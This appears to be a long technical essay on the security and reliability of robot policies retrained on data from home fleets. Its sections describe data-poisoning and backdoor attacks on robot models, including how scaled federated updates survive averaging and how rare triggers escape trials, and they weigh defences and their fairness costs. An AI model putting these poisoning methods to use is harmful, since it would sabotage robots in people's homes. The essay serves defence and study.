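False alarms would also be a problem in a large fleet. In the imaginary fleet that sends 500,000 episodes per round, a rate of 8.6% would mean about 43,000 false alarms per round. If 250 episodes contained a trigger and the detector caught 83% of them, about one alarm in 200 would be real. Fitting the detector on all ten tasks cut GoBA's false-alarm rate to 0.6%, but households keep asking for tasks the detector wasn't fitted on.

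A maker that knows the trigger may be able to remove the backdoor. *TMT* describes retraining the policy to act the same way whether or not the trigger is present. Success on LIBERO tasks with the trigger rose from almost zero to between 92% and 96%, while success without the trigger changed by at most 2.2 points.

### Which results carry over to a home fleet

| Experiment | Attacker controlled | Model and clean data | Poisoning rate | Result with trigger | Normal success | Physical robot |
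| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bühler and Schutera | Data | SmolVLA, 320 episodes | About 1% | 0% success at own task | About 50% | Yes |
| *State Backdoor* | Data, and the arm's position later | Five models, about 90 recordings per task | 10% | 90–98% failure | 79–97% | Yes |
| Zhou, Xiao and colleagues (GoBA) | Data | π0 and OpenVLA, 500 demonstrations per group of tasks | 10% | Attacker's task: 97.0% and 58.4% | 87–99% and 59–93% | No |
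| GoBA, rerun in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* | Data | Four models, about 500 demonstrations | 1% | Attacker's task: 8–17% | 69–90% | No |
| *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, own attack | Data, trigger tuning and training | OpenVLA-OFT, 495 demonstrations | 1% | Attacker's task: 86.4% | 95.2% | Separate test: 57.5% |
| Zhou, Wei and colleagues (INFUSE) | Base model before release | OpenVLA, then clean fine-tuning | None in fine-tuning | 0–5% success at own task | 92–98% | Separate test: about 5% success |
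| Syeda and Elmahallawy | Data | SmolVLA, two sets of recordings | 20% | 63–71% of predictions near target | 83–91% | Scripted demonstration only |

A policy can pass ordinary tests and still contain a backdoor, and this is the finding most likely to carry over to training on data from home robots. It held for different models, triggers and attackers, though GoBA's rerun at 1% noticeably reduced normal success on some models.

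The success rates are much less likely to carry over, because these policies were trained on a few hundred recordings of one task or a small group of similar ones. In a fleet of 10,000 homes, a 10% poisoning rate would require 1,000 hostile households. A small service like Tau is more exposed, because three bad recordings would be a noticeable share of its couple of hundred cleanings. However, Tau's operators would have to make the wrong movements themselves.

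None of these attacks had to get past a robot maker's data filters. A system that trains only on successful episodes would discard one in which the robot stands still, unless the household lied about the outcome. GoBA's demonstrations would be harder to filter out because the robot moves competently, but a reviewer who compared the video with the instruction would see that the robot had picked up the wrong object.

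An attacker who is only a customer would therefore most plausibly cause robots in a small fleet to fail sometimes around a rare object or phrase, for as long as the bad episodes stay in the training data. Reliably steering other people's robots through a chosen task seems to require more access, such as an employee, a data supplier or the publisher of a base model would have.

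## Limiting one household's influence on the shared policy

A maker can't tell in advance which customers are hostile, so it has to limit how much any one household can influence the policy. It can do this when a robot joins the fleet, when an episode arrives, during training and before releasing a new version. Most of the evidence on these safeguards comes from image classifiers and text predictors, not robots.

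### Accounts, devices and records of origin

A limit per household doesn't work if one attacker can pose as a hundred households. The maker can link each account to a payment card and an address, and restrict the number of robots at each address. The price of the robots also helps deter such attacks. A NEO rents for $499 a month, while *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) estimates that buying phones for an attack costs about $25 each. A cleaning service is cheaper to attack because a single visit from Tau costs $100.

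Device verification checks that a robot is running the maker's software. A chip in the robot can hold a secret key and use it to sign a statement of which software is running. This makes it harder to alter recordings on the robot, but it does not stop a customer from staging a scene in front of the cameras.

A signed record of origin would identify each episode's robot, time, policy version, any remote operator and whoever set the outcome label. The robot would compute a short digital fingerprint of the episode and sign it, so that later changes to any frame can be detected. The signature shows where a recording came from, but not whether the household was honest. The record is most useful when the maker learns that a household was hostile and needs to find all of its episodes. Neither Tau nor 1X seems to have published whether it keeps such records.

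### A cap on each household's episodes

If household *h* sends *n*ₕ episodes and the cap is *C*, the maker trains on at most *C* of them. The household's share of the training data is then

min(*n*ₕ, *C*) / Σⱼ min(*n*ⱼ, *C*),

where the sum covers all households. Suppose that one home in the imaginary fleet of 10,000 sends 5,000 episodes, while the others send 50 each. Without a cap, that home supplies about 1% of the data. With a cap of 50, it supplies 0.01%.

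Shejwalkar and colleagues found that a cap was highly effective against attackers who falsify labels to make a model less accurate overall. It is less reliable against backdoors. If 250 episodes are enough to plant a backdoor, a cap per round only delays the attacker, so the cap has to include old episodes that are still in the training data. A total cap of 10 episodes per home would force the attacker to use 25 homes, raising the monthly cost from $2,500 to about $12,500. The maker would also have to discard 80% of the honest data from a single round.

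A useful cap is harder to set for a small fleet. If a service with 200 recorded visits capped each home at two, one home could still supply 1% of the data. That is the poisoning rate in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, though the attacker there also controlled the training.

A cap also doesn't help when many people each send a little bad data. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (2026) argues that this is a serious threat to language models, and that it can come from participants who mean no harm. The equivalent for robots might be thousands of owners teaching their robots the same joke after watching a popular video.

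### Outlier filters and robust averages

Households can differ greatly in how much they would change the policy, even if each sends the same number of episodes. To measure this, the maker can train a copy of the current policy *θ* on one household's episodes. If the result is *θ*ₕ, the household's update is *Δ*ₕ = *θ*ₕ − *θ*. The simplest way to combine *n* households is to add their average update to the policy:

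*θ*(new) = *θ* + (1/*n*) Σ *Δ*ₕ.

An outlier filter removes suspicious updates first. Krum, a widely studied filter, keeps only the update closest to the others, and Multi-Krum keeps several. *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes another rule that finds the median update and averages only the updates similar to it in direction and size.

Robust averaging limits the effect of extreme values without having to decide who is hostile. Norm-bounding shrinks any update whose overall size exceeds a threshold *τ*:

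*Δ*ₕ → *Δ*ₕ · min(1, *τ*/‖*Δ*ₕ‖).

A trimmed mean treats each of the policy's weights separately. It sorts the *n* proposed changes from smallest, *x*₍₁₎, to largest, *x*₍ₙ₎, drops the *k* smallest and the *k* largest, and averages the rest:

(*x*₍ₖ₊₁₎ + … + *x*₍ₙ₋ₖ₎) / (*n* − 2*k*).

The median is simply the middle value, or the average of the two middle values.

Suppose one weight in the policy controls how hard the robot grips a wet glass. (Real weights rarely have such a clear meaning.) Nine honest homes propose increases of 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2 newtons. A hostile home that wants robots to break glasses proposes an increase of 51 newtons.

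| Method | Nine honest homes | With the hostile home |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain average | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| Norm-bounding, with a limit of 2 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Trimmed mean, dropping one value at each end | 1.0 | 1.025 |
| Median | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The trimmed mean works here because only one home is hostile. If a second one also proposed 51, one of the two values would remain after trimming and the result would be about 6.6. The median works as long as fewer than half of the homes are hostile, but it ignores how far the other values are from the middle.

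*Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) proves that preparing for too many attackers also increases the worst-case error. Suppose six homes propose 0 and four propose 1. A method guaranteed to withstand any four hostile homes has to return 0, because the four that proposed 1 might be hostile. If they are honest, the method has ignored four families, and the correct average was 0.4. In general, let *n* be the number of homes, *f* the number that are hostile and *g* the number the method is built to withstand. In the worst case, the squared error is at least *g*/(*n* − *f* − *g*) times the variance among the honest homes. With ten homes, all honest, this factor is 1/9 if the maker prepares for one attacker and 2/3 if it prepares for four.

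Robust averaging may also help little against an attacker who only gives false labels. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) proves that when participants' data differ enough, the plain average is close to the best possible defence against such attacks. Homes differ a lot, and the outcome label is the easiest thing for a customer to falsify. Robust averaging is therefore probably more useful against someone who has broken into a robot's software and can send any update.

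### Unusual homes can look hostile

The trimmed mean would also have dropped an honest proposal of 5 newtons from someone who uses heavy, weighted cups because of a tremor.

*Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) showed this effect with image classifiers. The attacker labelled pictures of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, and ten honest participants also had pictures of Southwest planes. Krum never selected an update from any of the eleven. Multi-Krum occasionally accepted one, but only when several of the honest participants took part in the same round. In another test, an honest participant had 588 extra, correctly labelled pictures of planes from a different airline, WOW. Krum rejected both the attacker and this participant, and the finished model was poor at recognising WOW planes.

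In a home fleet, the equivalent of the WOW pictures might come from a wheelchair user who keeps plates on the lowest shelf, or a blind person who needs every object returned to the same place. A Jewish family that keeps separate dishes for meat and milk would correct a robot for mixing up plates that look interchangeable to most households. If 20 homes in 10,000 did this, a trimmed mean that dropped the top and bottom 1% could remove their influence wherever their updates differed from the rest. The robot would then keep making the same mistake in those homes, however often the families corrected it. No published experiment seems to have measured this on a robot fleet, but *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) reports that standard defences can mistake minority groups' updates for attacks.

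Excluding unusual homes can make backdoors easier to plant, because it removes honest data that could counteract an attack on rare scenes. Wang and colleagues found that their attack weakened when honest participants had correctly labelled examples of the same rare objects, though it was still fairly strong when those participants held half of the examples.

Partial remedies exist. *FedPCA* (2025) tries to separate participants with wrong labels from those with rare data by comparing the model's error on each participant's data with how spread out those data are. A careful attacker might be able to imitate the pattern of rare data. *FedSurrogate* (2026) replaces only the suspicious layers of a flagged participant's model with the same layers from a similar trusted participant's model. But the replaced layers might encode what the model learned about an unusual household's needs.

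The maker could also have staff review rejected homes before excluding them. That would be fairer to the households in one way, but strangers would then watch disabled people and minority families in their homes more often than they watched anyone else.

### Audits of influential episodes

Reviewers can't watch 500,000 episodes per round, so they need a way to choose. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, estimate how much each demonstration helped or harmed a robot's success. They run the policy in *m* test trials and give each trial *τ* a result *R*(*τ*) of 1 for success or −1 for failure. The score of a demonstration *ξ* is

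*Ψ*(*ξ*) = (1/*m*) Σ_τ [*R*(*τ*)/*H*] Σ Σ *I*((*s*′, *a*′), (*s*, *a*)).

Here *I* estimates how much more likely the policy became to choose action *a*′ in test situation *s*′ because it had trained on action *a* in situation *s*. The inner sums cover every moment of the trial and the demonstration, and *H* adjusts for length. A demonstration gets a low score if training on it made the actions in failed trials more likely.

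This calculation used to take too much computation to be practical for a large VLA. *ATHENA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cut it from 8,054.6 to 25.7 processor-hours for about nine hours of simulated demonstrations. In tests on six tasks with physical robots, a policy trained on the best-scoring two-thirds of the data succeeded in 68.0% of trials, compared with 60.0% for one trained on all of it. With 150 trials per policy, chance could explain that difference. Choosing two-thirds of the data by expert-defined quality gave 47.3%, compared with 50.0% for choosing at random. A reviewer who removes the episodes that look clumsy might therefore make the policy worse.

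Even with the faster method, scoring 500,000 ten-minute episodes from a large fleet would take about 230,000 processor-hours if computing time grew in proportion to the data, so the maker would probably score only a sample.

Both studies were designed to improve performance, not to catch attackers. An audit based on ordinary test trials could easily miss a backdoor, because the poisoned episodes would have little influence on trials without the trigger. The method might work better after someone complained that a robot had done something strange in their home, because the maker could use that failure as the test and look for the episodes that made it more likely.

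### Trials before release

A maker can compare each new version of the policy with the old one on a fixed set of tasks and withhold the new version if it performs worse. Small drops are hard to detect. The maker would need about 3,800 trials of each version to have an 80% chance of noticing a fall in the success rate from 90% to 88%.

Backdoors are even harder to catch in trials. If a trigger appears in one test scene in 10,000, 1,000 trials have less than a 10% chance of including it. Wang and colleagues prove that checking a network for every possible backdoor is computationally intractable in general, and that a backdoor can be so rare that standard search methods are unlikely to find it. Trials therefore protect mainly against sabotage of common chores. A maker could release a version to a few homes first, as car companies do, but those homes might not contain the trigger either.

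Trials can also reveal the damage filters do to unusual households, if the maker includes their kitchens and reports their results separately. Results from 20 homes in 10,000 would barely affect an average over the whole fleet.

### Sending updates instead of footage

With federated learning, the maker's server receives only the robots' updates, averages them and returns the new policy. This would keep footage of a dinner guest out of the maker's video archive and away from its labelling company. It wouldn't make the guest anonymous, since updates can reveal camera images. For this reason, *RoboFL* (2026), a federated method for robots, makes no formal privacy guarantee.

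In *An Empirical Study and Open Testbed for Federated Fine-Tuning*, Duan, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested how well federated training works when every participant is honest. They divided 40 simulated tasks among eight participants. π0.5 succeeded 97.5% of the time after federated training and 97.0% after training on all the data in one place. Training only a small add-on to the model reduced the size of an update from 7.24 gigabytes to 0.24 gigabytes, with the same success rate. The smaller update is less than a sixth the size of one phone-packaging episode at AGIBOT's site.

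Federated training did much worse on physical arms. Success at stacking cubes fell from 70.8% to 55.0% with two sites, and from 67.8% to 43.3% with three. The robot usually reached the right cube but could not grip or place it precisely. All the arms were the same model, yet two sites' recorded wrist angles were about 100 degrees apart and did not overlap, probably because calibration and operators' habits differed. An outlier filter could easily flag one of those sites as an attacker.

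Duan and colleagues also let each participant keep part of the model private. In principle, an unusual home could then keep its own habits without influencing everyone else's robot. Keeping part private worked about as well as full sharing for π0.5, but the shared part could not control a robot by itself and scored 0%, so a new customer's robot would not work until someone trained the missing part.

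### How easily a few participants can plant a backdoor

With federated learning, an attacker who breaks into a robot can write the update directly instead of staging bad episodes. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) describes an attacker who trains a model with a backdoor, then enlarges the update so that it survives averaging with everyone else's, much as the hostile home proposed 51 newtons to move the average to 6. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, eight such attackers were enough to make the backdoor work half the time. It took 400 attackers to do the same when they could only poison their data.

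Shejwalkar and colleagues replied that most research assumed far too many attackers. To control a quarter of the users of Google's phone keyboard, for example, someone would need 250 million devices. They thought an attacker could realistically poison the data of up to 0.1% of participants, or take over the software of up to 0.01%. With plain averaging, poisoning the data reduced one image classifier's accuracy from 86.6% to 85.1%, and taking over the software reduced it to 82.9%. With norm-bounding or another robust average, the loss was at most about one percentage point. One reason is that the server uses only a small random selection of participants in each round, so most rounds include no attacker.

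The two findings can be reconciled because Shejwalkar and colleagues studied only attacks that reduce accuracy in general, which honest data counteract, and left out backdoors. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' eight attackers were exactly 0.01% of the participants, which is within the range that Shejwalkar and colleagues call realistic. Norm-bounding protects less well against backdoors. In Wang and colleagues' tests, it failed to stop an attacker who could only poison data when the backdoor concerned rare objects.

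More recent work supports a middle position. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six backdoor attacks with 100 participants. The server randomly selected 10 participants per round. Between 1% and 10% of all participants were hostile, and they could not enlarge their updates. Some attacks still worked well on images and text, but others became unstable or visibly damaged the model's normal performance. Seven of the nine industry platforms listed in the study had no specific defence against poisoning.

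This suggests that general sabotage of a large home fleet would be difficult, while a backdoor tied to a rare object remains plausible. The reassuring percentages don't apply to small fleets, because a single hacked robot among 1,000 is already 0.1% of the fleet, ten times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues considered realistic. Duan and colleagues' robot experiments included no attackers, so it is unknown how well a federated VLA would resist them.

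### Tracing bad data without identifying everyone

Federated learning also makes an attack harder to investigate, because reviewers have model updates instead of stored footage. Footage can show that someone put a strange object beside the sink, but an update is a list of millions or billions of numbers, and nobody can tell what happened in the kitchen by reading it.

Many systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that hides even the individual updates and gives the server only their sum. This protects households from a prying maker. In the wet-glass example, the server would receive the ten proposals' total of 60, but not the fact that one of them was 51. It could calculate the plain average of 6.0, but not the median or the trimmed mean. Each robot could limit the size of its own update before sending it, but a hacked robot might skip that step. Adding noise for differential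 privacy would work with secure aggregation. The noise also weakens backdoors, but Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that it made the model less accurate.

Storing footage creates a similar conflict. If the maker removes every link between episodes and accounts, it can no longer apply a cap over time, remove a hostile household's earlier episodes, or easily honour an honest household's request for deletion. *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* (2026) suggests counting how often the server rejects each participant, as a possible sign of malice. This requires a lasting identity for each home, and the blind person's household could build up a worse record than a patient attacker.

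The maker could instead label episodes with a random household code and have a separate team, or an outside organisation, keep the list linking codes to names and open it only for a deletion request or a serious investigation. Deciding how long to keep the list is difficult, because a backdoor might not be discovered for a year. Deleting the list early would not protect a household much if the maker kept the video, which shows the family's faces and the inside of their home.

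## How retraining changes the data and how homes drift

The shared policy can get worse even if every household is honest, because the recordings from customers' homes change between retraining rounds. The policy causes some of these changes through a feedback loop. If a robot folds sheets badly, people stop asking it to, and the next version trains on fewer recordings of sheet folding. Other changes, called distribution drift, would happen whatever the policy did, because people buy new dishwashers and winter evenings are darker.

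Changes caused by the robot and changes in the home can look the same in the data. If laundry requests halve in July, customers may have given up on the robot's folding, or they may be wearing fewer jumpers. Better folding would bring requests back only in the first case.

### Small errors within one task

A policy starts to change its own data within a single episode. Suppose a task has *T* steps, and the policy makes a mistake with probability *p* at each step in situations that the demonstrations cover. If mistakes didn't affect later steps, the robot would make *Tp* of them on average. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the total can instead grow with the square of the task's length, up to *T*²*p*, because one mistake can put the robot in a situation that no demonstrator faced.

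In the worst case, the robot cannot recover from a mistake, so every step after the first mistake is also wrong. With 100 steps and a mistake rate of 0.1% per step, the robot would get about 5 steps wrong on average, compared with 0.1 if mistakes did not affect later steps. Doubling the task to 200 steps raises the average from about 5 to about 19.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The policy first copies an expert's demonstrations. It then acts by itself, and the expert states what they would have done in each situation it reached. These answers join all the earlier data, the policy trains on the whole collection, and the process repeats. The extra cost, compared with the expert's own performance, is then at most

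*uTp*,

where *p* is now the mistake rate in situations that the policy itself reaches, and *u* is the most that one mistake can cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If an expert can always level a tilted plate within three steps, *u* is about 3 and the cost grows only in proportion to *T*. If the plate has smashed, *u* can be as large as the rest of the task and the guarantee is no better than before.

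DAgger is a helpful feedback loop because the policy's weaknesses determine which corrections it receives. Tau's technicians provide similar corrections when they take over from a stuck robot. A maker that phases out its operators loses this source of data.

Researchers have since disagreed about how serious compounding errors are. Foster, Block and Misra proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) that plain copying can avoid the quadratic growth if training penalises the policy according to the logarithm of the probability it gave to the expert's action. They also found that interactive correction cannot do better without further assumptions. In their experiments, policies trained to imitate experts at simulated robot walking and an Atari game got no worse as the task grew longer.

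Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, replied that such guarantees need a closer match to the expert than is possible when actions are continuous, as they are for a robot arm. They proved that with continuous actions, the error of a policy that responds smoothly and predictably to what it senses can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system that naturally damps small disturbances. In a simulated system built to be difficult, random movements eventually produced smaller errors than any of the learned policies.

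In that simulation, two common techniques reduced the problem. One generates actions from random noise, and the other commits to several actions at a time. The policy in *Learning While Deploying* does both. Varied demonstrations also help, as Simchowitz and colleagues proved for simple copying. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies deliberate exploration as a way to collect such demonstrations. Home recordings vary a lot, so compounding errors may be less of a problem for a fleet than the worst-case theory suggests. They are still most likely to occur in long chores.

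### When repeated retraining settles

The same thing happens on a larger scale between rounds. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies models whose predictions change the outcomes they predict. For example, if a bank's model rates an applicant as risky, the bank may charge more interest, which makes the applicant more likely to default.

Let *θₜ* be the model in round *t* and *D*(*θₜ*) the data that people generate while it is in use. Retraining chooses the next model to have the smallest average error, *ℓ*, on those data:

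*θₜ₊₁* = argmin_θ E[*ℓ*(*Z*; *θ*)], with *Z* drawn from *D*(*θₜ*).

The process has settled when retraining returns the model it started with. Whether it gets there depends on three numbers. The first, *ε*, is how strongly the model affects the data. If two models differ by a distance *d*, the data they generate differ by at most *εd*, measured by how far one set of data points would have to move to match the other. The second, *β*, limits how abruptly the slope of the error can change. The third, *γ*, is the minimum curvature of the error, so a large *γ* means that the data point firmly to one best model. Retraining converges if

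*ε* < *γ*/*β*.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the settling point by at most *εβ*/*γ*. If that factor is 0.5, ten rounds remove at least 99.9% of the distance. If it is 0.9, removing 90% takes at most 22 rounds.

Without the condition, retraining may never settle. Suppose customers correct a fast robot to move slowly and a slow one to move fast. A maker that trains only on the latest corrections would alternate between slow and fast policies, although a medium speed would have suited everyone. Perdomo and colleagues give a mathematical example of the same alternation.

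Even if retraining settles on one model, that model may not be the best available. It is the best model for the data it generates, but another model might generate better data. When the model affects the data only weakly, the one that retraining settles on is close to the best one.

These results guarantee nothing for a VLA, because its error does not have the simple bowl shape that the theorem requires. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that retraining is not guaranteed to settle if any of the assumptions fails. The theory also assumes that the same model always generates the same data, which ignores the seasons and customers' memories of the robot's past mistakes. Still, the theory suggests that makers should avoid training only on the newest episodes. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*,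 proved that reusing data from earlier rounds makes retraining settle in a broader class of problems, and found that retraining also settled faster in their tests.

### A rough method that counts as success

Retraining can settle on a behavior nobody wanted. In a hypothetical example, a robot has two ways to clear a table. The gentle way succeeds 90% of the time, while the rough way, which drags dishes across the wood, succeeds 95% of the time because the robot rarely loses its grip. Customers tap "done" when the table is clear and don't notice the faint scratches.

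At first the robot uses each method half the time. The maker then trains every new version only on the latest successful episodes, and the policy copies each method as often as it appears among them. If *q* is the rough method's share in one round, its share in the next is

0.95*q* / [0.95*q* + 0.90(1 − *q*)].

| Retraining rounds | Rough method's share | Success rate the maker sees |
| --- | --- | --- |
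| 0 | 50% | 92.5% |
| 10 | 63% | 93.2% |
| 20 | 75% | 93.7% |
| 40 | 90% | 94.5% |

A single round of retraining raises the rough method's share of the robot's work by only 1.4 percentage points, which no one would notice. With monthly releases, that share would reach three-quarters in under two years, and the maker's main measure of quality would rise the whole time. The process eventually settles, but only once the robot always uses the rough method.

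Better labels would reverse the drift. If the rough method scratches the table in a tenth of its successful attempts and the maker counts those as failures, its success rate drops to 85.5% and its share falls to 26% after 20 rounds.

Keeping old data would nearly stop the rise in the rough share. If half of every training set came from the original recordings, which contain the two methods equally, the share would level off at about 51%. Reinforcement learning like that in *Learning While Deploying* would also limit the rise, because it always adjusts a fixed reference policy instead of the latest version. If its critic scored the two methods 0.95 and 0.90, the rough share would rise to about 50.6% under the formula given earlier and stay there. *Learning from Fleet Experience* describes a system closer to the invented example, since it copies successes from a rolling window that leaves out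 the original demonstrations. However, staff label the episodes using detailed rules that can penalise some careless handling.

No household in this example is trying to corrupt the policy, so a search for suspicious accounts would find nothing.

### Tasks and homes that drop out of the data

Customers can also change the data by making fewer requests for tasks the robot often fails. Suppose a robot succeeds at washing dishes 90% of the time and at making beds 30% of the time. A maker that trains only on successful episodes gets 90 from 100 dishwashing requests and 30 from 100 bed-making requests. If customers then halve their bed-making requests, it gets only 15 from that task. The task that most needs data receives the least, and the fleet's average success rate rises because bed-making makes up a smaller share of its attempts.

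Some customers will stop using the robot altogether. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, modelled what happens when the people a system serves badly are more likely to leave. If *λₖ* is the expected number of users in group *k*, then in the next round it is

*λₖ* · *ν*(*Rₖ*) + *bₖ*.

Here *Rₖ* is the group's average error, *ν* is the fraction of users who stay at that level of error, and *bₖ* is the number who join. Suppose that 100 homes with tidy, open kitchens and 100 with cramped ones join a robot service each month. If 98% of the first group and 90% of the second stay from month to month, the groups will level off at 5,000 and 1,000 homes. Homes with cramped kitchens would make up half of the new customers but only a sixth of the fleet. Retraining would favour the open kitchens further, which could drive more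 of the others away.

This can happen even when two groups start out equal. In one simulation by Hashimoto and colleagues, both groups began with the same number of users and similarly accurate predictions. By chance, one group then supplied slightly less data, so the retrained model was slightly less accurate for that group and more of its users left. In most runs, accuracy for the shrinking group fell quickly after about 300 rounds. After 500 rounds, the group supplied almost none of the data.

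The researchers also tested the idea with 1,000 workers on an online platform, who copied out tweets in African-American or Standard American English using autocomplete systems trained on different mixtures of the two. The workers rated the system and said whether they would keep using it, and the researchers used the answers to simulate many rounds of retraining. The study measured only intentions, since nobody left a service. Workers assigned African-American English tweets also did not necessarily speak that way themselves.

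The proposed remedy changes what training tries to minimise. Instead of the average error, training minimises roughly the average of

max(*ℓ* − *η*, 0)²,

so examples with an error below the threshold *η* count for nothing and very large errors count most. The maker does not need to know who belongs to which group. In the autocomplete study, this raised the minority group's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share who would stay from 70% to 85%, at a small cost to the majority.

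This remedy conflicts with the outlier filters that protect a robot maker against data poisoning, because it gives the most weight to the episodes that fit the policy worst, which the filters remove. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker's data can easily resemble a minority group's, and they leave open whether one method can handle both attackers and minority groups.

A third effect is that people may adapt to the robot by leaving the dishwasher rack out, clearing the floor before it starts and buying plastic cups. This effect is harder to see because the robot succeeds more often, though some of the improvement comes from what the customers changed. The robot's recordings then contain fewer of the obstacles that a new customer's home will have. No published study seems to have measured how much people rearrange their homes for a general-purpose robot, or whether this makes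 the robot worse in homes that have not been rearranged.

### Copying a policy's own output

As robots work more independently, a growing share of their training data will record actions that an earlier policy chose. Language model developers have a similar worry about training on text that their models have put on the internet. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) reported in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that training indiscriminately on model output causes model collapse, a set of irreversible defects in which the rarest parts of the original data disappear first.

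Sampling alone can make rare examples disappear from the data. If something appears once in every 1,000 examples on average, a new set of 1,000 has a 37% chance of missing it. A model trained only on that set may never produce it, in which case it will also be missing from every later set.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found that the effect of retraining on model-generated data depends on whether the new data replace the old. They repeatedly trained small language models on children's stories and had each model write stories for the next. Errors grew every round and the text became garbled when the new stories replaced the old ones, but errors stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the originals. Replacing the originals with an ever-larger set of generated stories only slowed the decline, so training set size does not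 fully explain the difference.

In a simple linear model, if each round's data replace the previous round's, every round adds the same amount of error and the total grows without limit. If the data accumulate, round *i* adds error in proportion to 1/*i*², because the newest data are a shrinking part of the whole. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, so the total error stays below 1.65 times that of the first round.

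In a test with pictures of faces, the error still rose slowly even when the originals were kept, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) adds that a model trained on accumulated data can end up worse than one trained only on real data, because generated examples come to dominate. Adding fresh real data helps, and *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes work showing that doing so in every round prevents collapse.

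These results apply only partly to robots. When a language model writes a story, nothing outside the model checks it. In a robot's episode, the policy chooses the movements, but the camera images are real and physics determines whether a plate falls. A new grip that works gives the maker information that was not in the demonstrations. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, policies improved on all five tasks after training on the robots' own successes, so training on a policy's own output does not always cause decline.

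Retraining can reduce the variety in how a robot policy acts. Suppose a policy lifts most pans with one hand and uses two hands for a cast-iron pot that appears in one episode in 1,000. If the maker trains the next version on recent successes that include no such pot, that version may try to lift one with one hand. The mistake will be clear when the pot falls, but correcting it requires an example of the two-handed lift, either from an old recording the maker has kept or from somebody demonstrating it again.

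Copying a robot's real-world successes also does not always improve the policy. In the phone-packaging test from *Learning from Fleet Experience*, copying all successes equally made the policy worse, although staff had checked every outcome. The experiment did not establish whether a loss of variety was the cause. The safest course for a maker seems to be to keep its original demonstrations and continue collecting new ones from people, even after the robots can manage without them.

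### Changes that the policy does not cause

Homes would keep changing even if the maker never updated the policy. Wang and colleagues likewise write in Learning While Deploying that real-world deployment "is not a fixed test distribution".

The mix of customers may change fastest. Tau's first customers are unlikely to resemble the people who might book a robot cleaner in 2030. Suppose a robot succeeds in 95% of tasks in small flats and 75% in large family houses. If flats make up 90% of the fleet, the average is 93%. If families join until flats make up only 60%, the average falls to 87%, although the robot works as well as before in both kinds of home. Even if retraining improved the two rates to 96% and 78%, the average would be about 89%, still below the original 93%, and the maker might conclude that the update had failed.

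Some changes in a home come and go with the seasons. In winter, low sun shines into the robot's cameras, wet boots appear in the hall, and a Christmas tree stands where the robot used to turn. A maker that keeps only recent recordings will have discarded last December's by the time it needs them again.

New products change the data permanently. A manufacturer may redesign a detergent bottle, or a popular shop may start selling glasses with a thinner stem. Old recordings are then less useful and can be misleading, so the robot maker has to retrain on new recordings while keeping what still applies from the old ones.

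Hardware wears out gradually. The rubber on a robot's fingertips becomes smooth, its joints loosen and somebody knocks a camera slightly out of line. Faults that stop a robot are easy to notice. During the 96-robot run, one occurred every 22 minutes on average across the fleet, but they took up only 1.3% of robot time. But a robot with worn fingertips keeps working and sends back episodes in which a normal grip slips. If most of the fleet is the same age, the next policy may learn to grip harder, which would suit the old robots but be too strong for new ones.

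### Forgetting old skills

Updating a policy for new conditions can erase skills it had learned, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Any stretch of training data that leaves out an old skill can cause this, even without a feedback loop.

Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, measured forgetting on physical robot arms. They trained three versions of π0.5 on five one-armed tasks, with 500 demonstrations of each, and then tested each version on all five. Scores run from 0 to 100 and give credit for partly finished tasks. The first version learned the tasks one after another, training only on the current task. The second followed the same sequence but also practised on a small sample of earlier demonstrations, which is called experience replay. The third trained on all the tasks at once for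 the same number of steps as the second.

| Task, in order of training | Separate policy for each task | One task after another | With replay | All tasks at once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stack bowls | 100.0 | 20.0 | 100.0 | 97.5 |
| Hang up a cup | 97.5 | 0.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| Press a button | 100.0 | 20.0 | 100.0 | 33.3 |
| Fold a towel | 52.0 | 32.0 | 96.0 | 92.0 |
| Push a box | 85.0 | 85.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
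| Average | 86.9 | 31.4 | 97.2 | 82.6 |

Without replay, the policy fully retained only its newest skill. Replaying a small sample of earlier demonstrations prevented this. While the policy learned the fifth task, it could draw on only 25 of the 500 demonstrations of each earlier task, and these made up a fifth of the training batches. Results were similar on five two-arm tasks, with averages of 38.3 without replay and 97.2 with it.

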